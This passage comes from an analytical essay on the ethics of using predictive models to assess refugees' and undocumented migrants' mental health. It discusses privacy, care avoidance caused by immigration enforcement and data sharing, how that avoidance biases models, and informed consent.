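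Privacy was the most common concern, appearing in 134 of the studies (61%). Ninety-one (42%) discussed the collection of data without informed consent, 40 its use beyond the original purpose, and 35 people who lose out because they refuse to share data. In one study, researchers interviewed 198 refugees in Lebanon, Jordan and Uganda. Interviewees said that organisations asked intrusive questions without explaining why they needed the answers. Some felt they could not refuse to give UNHCR information because their access to aid depended on it.

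Sixty-six of the 218 studies discussed AI, including older work on algorithms and machine learning. The most common concern was bias that leads to an unfair distribution of aid (48 studies), followed by privacy and unreliable data (41 each). This order makes sense for mental health prediction too. The Cox's Bazar model ranked people less accurately in the host community than in the camps, so an agency that used it for both groups could overlook more people in one of them, even if no data leaked.

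These counts show what academics write about, not how often aid agencies harm people, because a study counted if it discussed an issue, whether or not the problem had occurred. Slightly more than half of the studies (113) gave at least one real example, but the examples usually came from news reports or other publications. Almost all the studies (206) had an author from a high-income country, while only four had one from a low-income country and seven had one from a humanitarian organisation. The review also left out reports by aid agencies and advocacy groups, where much of the evidence about the Rohingya registration appeared.

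Kreutzer and colleagues found that researchers pay more attention to new technologies than to the tools agencies use every day. Only seven studies mentioned software for entering survey answers on a phone or tablet, although many agencies rely on it. The studies hardly discussed spreadsheets either. Someone could easily leak a list of people with high depression scores by emailing a spreadsheet to the wrong partner organization.

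The review concludes that no existing guidance for humanitarian organisations covers all 22 issues in enough practical detail. Agencies can still decide to wait, as Oxfam did when it stopped using biometrics in 2015 while it assessed the risks. It adopted a policy on their ethical use in 2021.

### Digital mental health support in practice

In *How are you feeling today?*, a research report for UNHCR's innovation service, Raftree (2023) explored how technology could support young refugees' mental health, focusing on displaced and stateless adolescents in Asia and the Pacific. Raftree sees digital services as a possible way to reach more young people, and warns that surveillance and misuse of data can have especially grave effects on those who are displaced. The report includes a checklist for practitioners with a section on privacy and security, but it is not binding.

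UNHCR teams in the region had made little use of such services when Raftree wrote. They mostly used video calls and messaging in place of in-person meetings, such as support groups or therapy during the pandemic. A video session can create sensitive records, but it does not need a model to estimate who is ill. Raftree recommends involving young people in a detailed risk assessment before UNHCR starts any new programme.

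Kreutzer and colleagues' review groups studies by broad purposes, such as assessing needs, registering people or providing medical care, and does not count mental health prediction separately. It also includes proposals and theoretical discussions alongside real projects. The review therefore cannot show how widely agencies use mental health prediction. An agency that tried out prediction would have to record who opened the files, how many people refused to take part and whether anyone's health improved.

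In *Digital solutions for migrant and refugee health*, Matlin, Hanefeld and colleagues (2025) suggest questions to ask before introducing such a tool, including whether a firewall can separate it from immigration and police services, whether people can have their data deleted, and whether those who do not want to use it can still get care. That separation would be hard to achieve if a tool stored its results in the Rohingya registration records, because government officials already have access to parts of those records. An agency could instead keep the results in a separate clinical system, without the registration number that links them to a person's other records.

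## Fear of data sharing and avoidance of care

Patients may change their behavior because they know ICE could open their files, even if it never does. Someone who fears that a hospital will pass on their address may cancel an appointment, or keep it but refuse to give a Social Security number, leave a question about immigration status blank or pay the bill themselves. Researchers speak of a chilling effect when people avoid a service they are entitled to because they fear the consequences. People may avoid the treatment itself or only the public insurance that would pay for it, and the difference matters a great deal for their health.

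### What immigrants report in surveys

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey of 1,805 immigrants in the United States, which the health policy organisation KFF conducted with The New York Times between August and October 2025. KFF (2025) classified 151 respondents as "likely undocumented" because they said they were not citizens and had no green card or valid work or student visa. It did not ask them directly whether they were undocumented, and the group may include some asylum seekers and people with temporary protection.

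Among likely undocumented immigrants, 48% said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January 2025 because of immigration-related concerns, compared with 14% of all immigrants. The likely undocumented group included only 151 people, so its margin of error is plus or minus 10 percentage points. In the previous 12 months, 46% of this group had avoided applying for help with food, housing or health care because they did not want to draw attention to someone's immigration status, up from 27% in 2023. Since January 2025, 42% had dropped out of such a programme.

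A respondent counts toward the 48% if even one relative skipped a check-up, so the figure is not the share of people who went without treatment. KFF also found that 29% of all immigrants had skipped or postponed care in the past year. Of these, 63% cited cost or a lack of insurance, 42% could not find care at a suitable time or place, and 19%, or about 5% of all immigrants, cited immigration concerns. Cost and lack of insurance therefore keep many more immigrants from care than fear does, although fear is a bigger factor for people without legal status. Among likely undocumented parents, 43% said immigration concerns had led a child to miss or delay care.

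KFF's most direct evidence on data sharing is that 78% of likely undocumented immigrants, and 51% of all immigrants, were somewhat or very concerned that health care providers would give patients' information to ICE or Customs and Border Protection. People can have this concern and still seek care, and KFF suggests only that it may explain part of their reluctance to do so.

These answers are also more than a year old. KFF's later brief, *Health and Health Care Experiences of Immigrant Parents and Their Children*, which uses the same interviews, notes that they took place before ICE stepped up its public operations. In autumn 2025, 22% of immigrants already knew someone who had been arrested, detained or deported on immigration charges since January, according to a companion KFF report.

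Yoo (2026), in *Proof of Citizenship at the Point of Care*, analysed survey answers from 21,133 immigrants in California between 2019 and 2022. In the previous year, 15.7% had been asked for a Social Security number or proof of legal status when they tried to get medical care or enrol in school. After adjustment for age, income and other factors, these people were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have delayed or gone without care, but no more likely to lack a regular doctor or clinic.

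The request may have deterred them from getting treatment, but Yoo points out that the survey cannot establish this. People who need a lot of care, for instance, have more chances to face such a request and to miss a treatment. Only about one in ten of the Californians approached took part in the survey. People who fear official questions are probably among the most likely to refuse, so surveys may understate that fear.

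### Comparing places with more and less enforcement

Researchers can use natural experiments to study behaviour without relying on people's own explanations for it. They look for a change in enforcement that reached some places or groups before others, then check whether behaviour changed in the same pattern.

In the late 1990s, the 33 districts of the US immigration service operated largely independently. Between 1995 and 1999, arrests per non-citizen nearly tripled in the district covering Arizona and Nevada, rose by 60% in California and fell slightly around Illinois. *Inside the Refrigerator* (Watson, 2014) uses these differences to study participation in Medicaid, which covered many children whose parents could not join it themselves. In an article for the London School of Economics (2014), Watson reports that a doubling of arrests reduced participation among low-income children of non-citizens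 by 9 to 11 percentage points, from a base of 45%. Participation also fell among those children who were themselves US citizens. There was no comparable drop among children of citizen parents, so a general problem with Medicaid in those districts is unlikely to explain the effect.

Parents had some reason to worry about the forms. A 2003 federal report looked at six welfare offices. Two told applicants that their information would go to the immigration service, and only one promised that it would not.

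Alsan and Yang (2018), in *Fear and the Safety Net*, studied Secure Communities, a programme that let ICE check the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested. Counties joined at different times from 2008 onwards. They compared Hispanic households with white and Black households in the same county, before and after it joined, and then compared that change with the change in counties that had not yet joined. They included only households headed by US citizens, whom ICE cannot deport, and focused on those whose head had not finished high school.

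After a county joined, the share of these Hispanic households receiving food stamps fell by 2.1 percentage points, or about a tenth. The share receiving Supplemental Security Income, which supports disabled and older people on low incomes, fell by 1.6 points, or 30%. The drop was larger where more citizens lived with non-citizens, and almost undetectable in "sanctuary cities", which did not consistently hold people for ICE. Alsan and Yang conclude that citizens probably feared exposing relatives or friends.

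People gave up food stamps even though Secure Communities shared police fingerprints, not benefit records. They seem to have assumed that anything they told one part of the government would reach the rest. If so, a clinic's promise about its own database may not reassure patients who have just seen another agency hand over data.

Neither study measured health or doctor visits, and a child's Medicaid status does not show whether the child sees a doctor.

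### The enforcement period of 2025 and 2026

ICE greatly expanded its operations in Los Angeles in early June 2025. Researchers at the University of Southern California and elsewhere used hospital records to compare emergency visits by foreign-born and US-born patients at three public hospitals that treat many immigrants. *As Immigration Enforcement Increased in L.A., Foreign-Born Patients Made Fewer ER Visits* (Millman, 2026) reports that visits by foreign-born patients fell by more than 20% relative to those by US-born patients in the first four weeks. By October the gap had narrowed to 10%.

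Among the foreign-born patients who did come, the hospital admission rate rose relative to US-born patients, by 4.8 percentage points for people born in Mexico and 5.1 points for those from Central or South America. Some may have become sicker because they waited. The rate would also rise if people with minor problems stayed at home while the seriously ill kept coming, and the admission figures alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

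*Trends in Emergency Department Visits Among Undocumented Patients* (Salhi, Rapaport and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency department visits at five Massachusetts hospitals in the 24 weeks before and after 21 January 2025, the day after the government ended its policy of limiting immigration arrests at hospitals and other protected places. The hospitals do not record immigration status, so the researchers counted patients who had no recorded insurance or had a limited form of state insurance open to undocumented people. Visits fell by 11.2% among adults in this group and 13.4% among children, while total visits hardly changed. Some of the decline may be due to patients leaving the area or the country rather than avoiding care.

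In the same study, visits by Spanish speakers fell by only 1.7%, whereas visits by Portuguese speakers, many of whom probably came from Brazil, fell by 17.2%. A researcher who used Spanish as a proxy for undocumented status would have found almost no effect. The same caution applies to Chicago, where *Pediatric no-shows increased during ICE surge in Chicago* (Kellner, 2026) reports that Latine and Spanish-speaking families became more likely to cancel or miss children's appointments.

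None of these studies counts mental health visits separately. Watson found that healthy children were the most likely to lose Medicaid when arrests rose, presumably because parents took the risk for a sick child but not for preventive care. People may give up therapy sooner than emergency care, because depression rarely forces someone to see a doctor on a particular day and therapy requires repeated trips and intimate disclosures. But distress caused by enforcement could also bring in new patients, so the number of visits could stay the same while more people went untreated.

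Low use of mental health care is also not evidence of fear by itself. *Mental healthcare utilization among migrants and Swedish-born adults accounting for probable needs* found that in Sweden in 2006 and 2007, migrants from outside Europe who used outpatient mental health care made a third fewer visits than Swedish-born users, after adjustment for psychological distress. In 2021 and 2022 they made 10% fewer visits, a difference that could have been due to chance. Language barriers, waiting times or unfamiliarity with the system can produce such gaps even when there is no threat of deportation.

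### Fear of records and fear of arrest

Evidence that immigration enforcement keeps people away from care does not show that data sharing does. The two are hard to separate in the Los Angeles comparison, because ICE expanded its operations there in early June 2025 and the federal Medicaid agency began sharing Californians' data with immigration authorities on 13 June. Patients who stayed at home that month may have feared the data sharing, the agents on the street or both.

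Fear of being seen can be enough to keep migrants from seeking care. Mental health teams working with migrants in Latin America report in *We have to keep moving* that fear of deportation keeps many people from leaving their shelter or camp, which isolates them from services and worsens their mental health. A promise to keep clinic files confidential would not help someone who is afraid to travel to the clinic.

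Enforcement also harms mental health directly. In KFF's survey, 77% of the likely undocumented reported more stress, anxiety or sadness, trouble sleeping or eating, or a worsening health condition because of immigration-related worries. So did 29% of naturalised citizens. Zocalo Health, which runs clinics in California and Maryland, screens all its patients for problems such as anxiety and depression. WNYC's *One clinic tracks the heavy toll Trump's immigration crackdown takes* reports that, as the company's head of behavioural health told NPR, the results showed a clear rise in distress during periods of intense enforcement. The results leave out anyone too frightened to come. If someone stops coming to therapy and becomes more depressed, the missed sessions may therefore explain only part of the change, since enforcement itself can cause distress.

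The clearest evidence on avoiding records comes from an earlier policy that involved no raids. In September 2018 the US government announced plans to widen the "public charge" rule, under which it can refuse permanent residence to people it expects to depend on public benefits. The proposal counted Medicaid as one of those benefits. *Self-Pay Emergency Department Visits by Undocumented Patients After 2018 Public Charge Announcement* (Haro-Ramos, Axeen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 375,258 emergency visits to public hospitals in Los Angeles. It classified foreign-born patients without a Social Security number as likely undocumented, after excluding those with insurance that undocumented people could not get.

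After the announcement, the share of visits billed to the patient rose by 2.1 percentage points more among likely undocumented patients than among US-born patients. This corresponds to about 1,755 visits that emergency Medicaid might have covered. The average number of visits per patient barely changed, and the paper's totals work out at about 5,570 visits a month before the announcement and 5,680 after it. Many patients seem to have kept going to the hospital but avoided being recorded in Medicaid, and so were billed themselves. The hospitals' standard charge for a simple emergency visit was $5,670, though patients often pay less than such charges.

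There are two reasons to be cautious about the study's findings. The public charge rule penalised people for using benefits, so a patient might have paid privately even if they trusted Medicaid to keep their address secret. Also, a legal immigrant who withheld their Social Security number out of fear would have been counted as likely undocumented. Still, the study shows that avoiding a government record is different from avoiding treatment, a difference that is easy to miss when a survey asks about "avoiding programmes".

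Since July 2023, Florida hospitals that accept Medicaid have had to ask patients about their immigration status. According to a Politico analysis cited by the Anchorage Daily News (2024), spending on emergency Medicaid for immigrants without legal status was $148.4 million in 2022 and $67 million in the first ten months under the law. At that rate, a full year would cost about $80 million, a fall of 46%. Governor Ron DeSantis presented the drop as a success. It saves public money, at least at first, but the figures do not show whether patients went untreated, paid for themselves or left Florida. The same law also required larger private employers to check whether new workers had permission to work, which gave people another reason to leave the state.

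It is similarly unclear why people left Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid programme, which had expanded to cover low-income adults regardless of immigration status. In 2025 enrolment fell more than twice as fast among people covered by the expansion as among others. The UCLA Latino Policy and Politics Institute considers about a third of the decline among expansion enrollees consistent with a chilling effect. Latino and non-Latino members of this group left at similar rates, which fits fear of a shared database better than fear of raids, since Latinos are the most likely targets of raids. The similar rates would equally fit a response to the governor's May 2025 proposal to freeze coverage from 2026. The institute also mentions seasonal patterns and rising wages as possible causes.

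Video appointments could help separate fear of arrest on the way to a clinic from fear of the clinic's records. Patients with the first fear should be willing to switch to video, but those with the second have no reason to. A study comparing missed video and in-person therapy sessions before and after a known data transfer would be more informative about data sharing than another count of emergency visits.

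### What patients and clinicians say

Interviews can explain why someone avoided care, which hospital statistics cannot. In Florida, the clinic Grace Medical Home put up signs and told patients that they could decline the hospital question about their immigration status and still receive care, and that the state would not learn how any individual had answered. Its chief executive told CBS News that staff had explained this many times, "but the fear was real". One woman hesitated before eventually going to an emergency room. Accurate information about a safeguard does not help much if patients do not believe it or expect the government to change the safeguard later.

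Advice has become harder to give since the Medicaid transfers. Andrew Cohen, a lawyer at Health Law Advocates in Massachusetts, points out in WBHM's *Medicaid can share data with ICE* that the federal government probably already has the details of people enrolled in Medicaid. Staying enrolled may therefore add no risk, although Cohen warns that it may not be safe for everybody. But someone who enrolls for the first time could give the government an address it may not already have.

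Interviews are poor evidence of how many people avoid care. In 1994 California voters passed Proposition 187, which would have denied undocumented migrants most public services and required health workers to report them. The systematic review *The adverse health effects of punitive immigrant policies in the United States* describes a study in which 65% of primary care directors thought visits had fallen or knew of someone who had delayed care, but actual visits had not decreased significantly. These findings can both be true, because directors may remember individual patients who were too scared to come even if there were too few of them to noticeably change the total. At an eye clinic, however, new walk-in visits fell significantly and recovered only after a court suspended the measure.

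Studies of hospital patients can show why some people came late, but they miss those who never came. *Anti-immigrant Rhetoric and the Experiences of Latino Immigrants in the Emergency Department* (Ornelas, Torres and colleagues, 2021), for example, analysed statements by patients at three California hospitals. The accounts described here also concern hospitals and insurance, so they do not show whether a refugee would trust a mental health app or a model that estimates their risk of depression. An anonymous test on the user's own phone, like the one planned in the German TraM project, might seem safer than a clinic, but users would have to believe that no data leaves the phone.

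Some clinicians respond by recording less. KFF's *Florida’s Recent Immigration Law Could Have Stark Impacts for Families* notes that the American Medical Association suggests not explicitly recording the immigration status of patients or their relatives in health records. Florida's law pushed hospitals to collect this information, and KFF Health News' *Doctors Hesitate to Ask About Patients’ Immigration Status Despite New Florida Law* describes clinicians' reluctance to comply. Many patients also refused to answer. In the state's first official report, fewer than 1% of hospital admissions and emergency visits involved someone who said they were in the country illegally, according to Florida Politics' *Less than 1% of hospital admissions, emergency room visits*. Because so many answers are missing, this figure is not a reliable measure of how many undocumented patients the hospitals treated.

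Leaving immigration status out of a patient's record does not fully hide it. Researchers in Los Angeles identified likely undocumented patients from their country of birth, a missing Social Security number and their type of insurance. An immigration officer who had the same hospital file could do this too.

### How avoidance distorts predictions

If frightened people stay out of the data, a model learns only from everyone else. Suppose 400 undocumented migrants live in a district where ICE has made many arrests. Half of them are very frightened, and 100 of these 200 are depressed. Among the 200 calmer residents, 40 are depressed, so the true rate is 35%. An aid organisation surveys the district to train a model. All the calmer residents take part, but 150 of the frightened ones do not open the door. If the 50 who do are depressed as often as the rest of the frightened group, the survey finds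 65 depressed people among 250, or 26%.

A model that uses data on where people live, but not on how frightened they are, would then predict 104 cases in the district instead of 140. Among the 200 frightened residents it would predict 52 cases, although there are 100. Even with complete data it would predict only 70 in this group, because it could not distinguish frightened residents from calm ones. The missing answers lower the prediction by another 18.

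In a second hypothetical district of 400 residents, there are no arrests, everyone answers, and 100 people are depressed. The model would predict almost the same number of cases in both districts. An organisation that divided its counsellors by these predictions would send about half to each district, although the first has 40% more depressed people.

The usual tests would not reveal the error, because the test data also come from the 250 people who answered. The true rate among those people is 26%, so the model would appear well calibrated.

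The example assumes that frightened people are depressed more often. *Heat-related illness symptoms and mental health in Florida farmworkers* (Castellano, Puentes and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence for this. The researchers asked 53 farmworkers whether they or someone they knew had felt discouraged from going to hospital because of questions about immigration status. Those who said yes averaged 6.59 on the PHQ-9 depression scale, compared with 3.00 among the others. The sample is tiny, and the workers were in contact with a farmworkers' association, so the most isolated people were probably missing from this study as well.

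A model can also overestimate how common illness is if it is trained on records from a clinic that people with few symptoms avoid while severely ill people keep coming. Watson's study found a similar pattern in Medicaid, where healthy children were more likely than sick ones to drop out. Developers therefore need to find out who is missing from each data source before they can say whether a model trained on it will overestimate or underestimate illness.

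Survey researchers often correct for missing people by giving more weight to respondents who resemble them. In the example, counting each of the 50 frightened respondents four times would restore the true rate of 35%. This works only if the organisation knows how many residents are frightened, and if the frightened residents who answer are similar to those who do not. The organisation would also have to ask people how much they fear deportation and store their answers, which would come close to a list of who lacks legal status.

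## Whether refugees can consent to being predicted

An organisation that wants to survey frightened people has to ask their permission, and it should be clear about what they would be permitting. In medical and research ethics, informed consent usually requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it, decide voluntarily and have the mental capacity to decide.

An organisation may want to use people's data to train a model, or it may want to score them with a trained model. The people interviewed in Cox's Bazar supplied training data, but an aid agency that adopted the model would mostly score people who were never interviewed. Someone could reasonably agree to have their data used for training but refuse to be scored, because training rarely changes anything for them, whereas a score can lead to a stranger visiting their home.

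### Information and understanding

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, argue that organisations cannot give proper notice when they collect data, because much of the data's value lies in uses nobody has thought of yet. Interviewers who visited the Cox's Bazar camps in 2019 could have said that researchers might reuse the answers, but not which answers would turn out to indicate depression. Barocas and Nissenbaum also describe a "transparency paradox", in which a notice simple enough to follow leaves out important details, while a complete one confuses even experts.

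Both arguments have less force when an agency wants to score people. By then it knows what it will estimate, about whom and why. The interviewers in 2019 could not have described the model, but that does not excuse an agency that uses it today without telling anyone. The agency can also explain briefly that it will use a family's answers about food and housing to guess who may be depressed, that the guess will often be wrong, that a health worker may visit, and that nobody loses anything by refusing. People can consent to this without knowing how logistic regression works, just as patients can consent to an operation without knowing how the anaesthetic works. A health worker can check that someone has understood by asking them to explain in their own words what will happen to their answers.

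It is harder to be honest about who may see the score later. The Medicaid transfers showed that promises about this can be unreliable. A truthful notice in a camp would have to include the risk that a government might one day obtain the list. This warning will deter some people who would have benefited from a visit. Without it, more people would sign, but they would not know the main risk they are taking.

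Some mental health projects have assessed people without asking for their consent. *Themes for Responsible Public Governance*, part of a report on algorithms in mental health, describes Good Thinking, a London service that shows adverts to people whose searches or posts suggest poor sleep, isolation or heavy drinking. The people who see the adverts do not know that they are dealing with the health system. The same report covers an app from the charity Samaritans that let people monitor someone else's social media account for signs of distress. Samaritans abandoned it in 2014 after a public backlash. The two projects carried very different risks. People can ignore Good Thinking's adverts, and the health system never received the personal data used to target them, whereas a malicious acquaintance could use the Samaritans app to learn when someone was at their most vulnerable.

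### Pressure and lack of alternatives

Refugees may be able to consent even though they have so little choice, because a lack of choice can mean several things, and not all of them make consent invalid.

An agency coerces a refugee if it threatens to withhold food she is entitled to unless she agrees to have her mental health scored. Her consent is then void, even if the score would benefit her. Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it distorts a person's judgement of the risk, as when a hungry family gives the names of undocumented relatives in exchange for a sack of rice. Ordinary payment for an hour's interview is not undue inducement, because a refugee who accepts it out of need may still judge the risk well.

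A person may also have no good alternative. If the only counselling in a camp comes through a programme that uses a model, a depressed man may feel he has to join. A patient with appendicitis may die without surgery, yet surgeons rightly accept the patient's consent. The man in the camp could be exploited, however, because he would accept almost any terms and the programme could ask for far more information than it needs. The remedy is to make the terms fair, since declaring him unable to consent would only take away the one option he has.

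Whether people feel free to refuse depends on what they believe will happen, whatever the official rules. In the Rohingya registration, UNHCR says refugees could refuse without consequences, while one refugee says he could not say no. Both may be true. If so, he did not choose freely, even though nobody threatened him. The Social Research Association's *How can social research give a voice to refugees?* advises researchers to make clear that refusing has no negative consequences, particularly when organisations that support refugees are involved. Refugees may not believe this if they hear it from the official who hands out the ration cards. It would be better for someone else to ask, on another day, and for the ration staff not to know who refused. The agency should also count refusals. A rate close to zero does not prove that people felt pressure, but it is a good reason to ask some of them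 privately whether they thought they could refuse.

Asylum seekers may agree to be predicted because they hope a high score will support their claim, even though nobody has suggested it will. Anyone who agrees for this reason has misunderstood what the score is for, and staff should correct the mistake before accepting their consent.

### Capacity and vulnerability

A diagnosis of PTSD does not by itself show that a refugee cannot consent. Many refugees have lived through violence, and PTSD can affect concentration, sleep and trust in officials, but capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. A clinician assesses it by finding out whether the person can understand the choice, weigh it up and communicate a decision. If PTSD removed the capacity to consent, about four in ten displaced adults could not agree to a blood test, based on the pooled estimate of 39.6%. Screening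 would also be circular, because an agency would have to find out who had PTSD before it knew whom it could ask for consent.

History gives us reasons to be wary of this inference. Skorburg, O'Doherty and Friesen (2024), in *Persons or Data Points?*, note that people often justify harmful psychiatric treatment by depicting patients as lacking capacity or rationality. They also mention "drapetomania", a diagnosis doctors once gave to slaves who ran away. Even if a refugee lacked capacity, an agency would not be free to do as it liked. Someone else would have to decide in the refugee's interests, and a refugee who has lost their family may have nobody suitable.

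Trauma is a reason to ask for consent more carefully. An interviewer can keep the conversation short, let the person bring a friend, and return for the answer a few days later.

Ethics committees often classify refugees as a vulnerable group. The philosopher Florencia Luna objects to using vulnerability as a label and describes it instead as layers that depend on a person's circumstances, so a person can have several and can also lose them. A Syrian woman in Lebanon who has no residency permit, cannot read and depends on an agency for food has three layers. Keeping her data from the authorities reduces the danger of having no permit, explaining the request for consent aloud addresses her inability to read, and separating that request from food distribution addresses her dependence on the agency. A Syrian doctor with secure status in Germany may need none of these measures. Pozzi and De Proost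 (2025), in *Keeping an AI on the mental health of vulnerable populations*, likewise write in a footnote that refugees are not a vulnerable group as such, although the rest of their article treats them as one.

On Luna's account, a prediction can also make someone more vulnerable. If an agency wrongly lists a healthy man with a secure job as probably having PTSD, he gains a new layer of vulnerability and may not know about it.

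### Predictions about people who refused

A model can still make predictions about people who refused to supply data to train it. Barocas and Nissenbaum give the example of the US retailer Target, whose analysts examined what women on its baby shower registry had bought, worked out which purchases tended to accompany pregnancy, and looked for the same pattern among other customers. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the small group who revealed that they were pregnant allowed the company to estimate whether everyone else was.

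The survey in Cox's Bazar covered about one in 260 of the Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. If one more person had refused to take part, the model would have been practically the same. A refugee who wants to avoid the model's predictions has to keep the agency from obtaining or using the facts the model needs about her, which is difficult if she has already given the agency those facts in order to get food.

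Mühlhoff (2023) argues in *Predictive privacy* that people who consent are also deciding for others, who may later face worse treatment because of the data. Removing names does not prevent this, because training a model requires only the link between facts about a person and their condition. Mühlhoff defines a violation of "predictive privacy" as predicting personal information about a person or group without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment.

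This definition is too broad to be a good rule for health care. Triage means treating people unequally, for example by sending a health worker to some shelters before others. If the agency had not told people about the model, the visits would count as a violation even if their only effect was to get depressed people help sooner. Mühlhoff's second definition, protection of the community against the predictive power of large data processors, suits refugees better. Much of the article concerns technology companies, but a family in a camp depends on UNHCR and the host government far more than a Facebook user depends on Facebook.

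Sharing data that will be used to make predictions about other people is not always wrong. Patients who join a drug trial help doctors make estimates about people with the same illness who never joined, and most of those people would be glad of it. If anyone wrongs a man who refused to answer a survey, it is the organisation that later scores him against his will, not the neighbour who answered. Mühlhoff wants people to be more aware that their data can harm others, but mainly proposes regulating those who build and use the models.

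The model can still be used to make predictions about those who refuse, but if they differ from the volunteers, it will probably be less accurate for them, as it was in the host community near Cox's Bazar.

Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, propose a way to hold organisations to account for what they infer. Before using high-risk inferences on a large scale, an organisation would have to explain three things:

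- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the purpose
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could also challenge unreasonable inferences afterwards. The right would apply to inferences that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and to those that are hard to verify but influence important decisions. Researchers could still develop a model without justifying it first, since they cannot show how well it works until they have built it.

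The Cox's Bazar depression model might pass this test if an agency used it to choose which blocks to visit first and could justify reusing answers about food. The PTSD model would probably fail on reliability, because most of its flags are wrong. Neither model would be relevant to an asylum decision.

Mühlhoff considers the proposal too weak, because accuracy does not make it legitimate to treat people differently on the basis of a prediction. That objection seems right only for some uses. An agency deciding whom to visit should care about accuracy, since errors send counsellors to the wrong shelters. But if immigration lawyers used predictions to portray detainees as dangerous, a more accurate model could do the detainees more harm. Statistical reliability therefore cannot justify a prediction unless its purpose is also acceptable. Wachter and Mittelstadt's second requirement covers purpose,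 and they add that organisations should not decide alone whether an inference is worth the intrusion. The proposal also has a practical weakness for refugees, who cannot challenge a score they have never heard of and normally cannot take UNHCR to court.

### Continuing consent and community participation

Social scientists who work with refugees have long known that a signature on the first day is little proof of consent. Mackenzie, McDowell and Pittaway (2007), in *Beyond 'do no harm'*, favour a process in which researchers and participants renegotiate consent as the work develops. A guide from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) reports a consensus that consent should be an ongoing partnership between communities and researchers, though debate continues about how to put this into practice.

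Continuing consent to prediction would mean asking people again before using their answers to estimate something new. This would solve much of the problem of unforeseen inferences, but it conflicts with anonymity, which also protects people. The public data from Cox's Bazar contain no names, so researchers who use them cannot ask for permission again. Someone would have to keep a file linking names to answers about hunger, trauma and depression, which would be far more dangerous than the anonymous data. Asking again is usually safer when an agency wants to score individuals, because the agency has to know who they are anyway.

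Withdrawing consent has limits too. An agency can delete a person's score and stop making new ones. But removing their answers from the training data hardly changes the model, and nobody can take back a copy of their records that a government already has.

Mackenzie and colleagues also argue that researchers should not only avoid harm but design projects that benefit the refugees or communities who take part. By this standard, a research team that publishes a model and does nothing more has not done enough, even if no data leak. The team could share its results with the clinics in the camp, or help validate the PHQ-9 in Rohingya, which would be useful even if nobody adopted the model.

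Because a model affects people who never agreed to it, it makes sense for their community to have a say in whether it should exist. Skorburg and colleagues worry that machine learning turns patients into collections of data points just as mental health researchers are beginning to involve them more. They cite a survey in which 90% of service users agreed that they had a fundamental right to take part in mental health research as researchers. Involving them can also improve the research. In one project, service users conducted the interviews, which may have brought out criticism of services that would otherwise have gone unheard. Refugees who helped design a survey might point out that a question sounds like a test of eligibility for food, or that people will not answer it in front of their relatives.

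Lokot, Hashmi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Always the Ideal?* that attempts to involve refugees may be tokenistic, and question the assumption that more participation is always better. A camp committee may consist of men with good connections to the authorities, while a woman who is depressed after an assault has good reason not to attend. Undocumented migrants may be unable to meet safely, and a list of those who attended would itself be sensitive. Community approval is a good additional condition for using a model, but it cannot override an individual's refusal to be scored.

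### Duties that do not depend on consent

Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent, but they argue that it should never have been the only protection for privacy. Patients in medical research are asked for consent only after an ethics committee has decided that the risks are reasonable, whereas in data processing consent often makes almost any practice permissible.

For refugees, this means an agency should have duties that it cannot avoid by obtaining a signature. It should collect only the data it needs, keep scores away from people who could use them against refugees, delete the scores once they have served their purpose, and offer help to those it flags. A hungry person can agree to bad terms, so the terms should be acceptable before anyone is asked to consent. Consent then lets people refuse a practice that is already reasonably safe, which is much easier to achieve than making an unsafe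 practice legitimate.

This approach puts a lot of trust in the agency, and the history of Medicaid data shows that even a court order may not prevent careless sharing. Consent would not have prevented it either, because patients who had consented would have been just as exposed when officials selected the wrong records. A court or an ethics committee can at least enforce a duty, whereas consent tends to shift the responsibility to the patient.

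### The cost of not predicting

If an agency decides that refugees cannot consent and therefore refuses to use the model, that can also harm people, although the harm is harder to see. By the rough calculation given earlier, screening by predicted risk in the camps would find about 90 more people with elevated depressive symptoms per 1,000 residents than screening at random. Without the model, these 90 may go unnoticed, and nobody will complain because those people will never know that a health worker might have visited.

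Excluding refugees from research has a similar effect. *AI-Based Approaches to Refugee Mental Health Care* points out that most AI models learn from data on people in rich Western countries and may be biased when used elsewhere. If ethics committees turn down every study in a refugee camp, understaffed agencies may still buy such a model, and nobody will know how badly it works there. Exclusion can also be disrespectful, since it can imply that an adult who has led a family across a border is unable to answer a questionnaire.

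These arguments support research more strongly than routine use. The benefit to the 90 people is only potential, since none of the studies described earlier shows that acting on a prediction improves health. Prediction should also be compared with the best alternative, not with doing nothing. An agency could instead announce where to find a counsellor and let people come on their own. This needs no model, although it will miss people who are too ashamed or exhausted to come.

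Helping people first and explaining later can damage their trust. Pozzi and De Proost mention the company Koko, which used the language model GPT-3 to give emotional support to about 4,000 people without asking for their consent. Many felt betrayed when they found out. Refugees who discovered that an agency had secretly scored them might feel the same, and some might stop answering questions about food.

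How much permission an agency needs should depend on what it does with its predictions. Ranking blocks without naming residents requires a public explanation and perhaps the community's agreement, but not a signature from every resident. Before flagging individuals, the agency should tell people and make it easy to refuse. It should ask for explicit permission each time it wants to pass a score to anyone outside the health team.

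### Scores and people's own accounts

A refugee's consent to being predicted does not settle how much weight the score should have against what the refugee says. Pozzi and De Proost examine a related problem with chatbots. In March 2016 the Silicon Valley start-up X2AI launched Karim, a chatbot that offered psychological support in Arabic to Syrian refugees in Lebanon by text message or Facebook Messenger. Karim was a version of Tess, a US chatbot that supplemented human therapists, but no trained professional supervised Karim's conversations. According to Madianou (2021), X2AI reportedly tested it on only 60 Syrians, "mostly men and boys", in a country with more than a million Syrian refugees.

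Pozzi and De Proost's objection builds on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, wronging people in their capacity to know things. A listener who believes someone less because of prejudice commits one form of it. Christopher Hookway extended the idea to cover exclusion from a shared inquiry. For example, a teacher may answer a pupil's factual questions but ignore a question meant to advance the discussion. Patients in therapy report symptoms, but they also form their own explanations, question them and sometimes change their minds. Pozzi and De Proost argue that Karim left little room for this, and that its makers treated refugees as test subjects instead of involving them in its design. They conclude that a shortage of therapists does not justify this new injustice.

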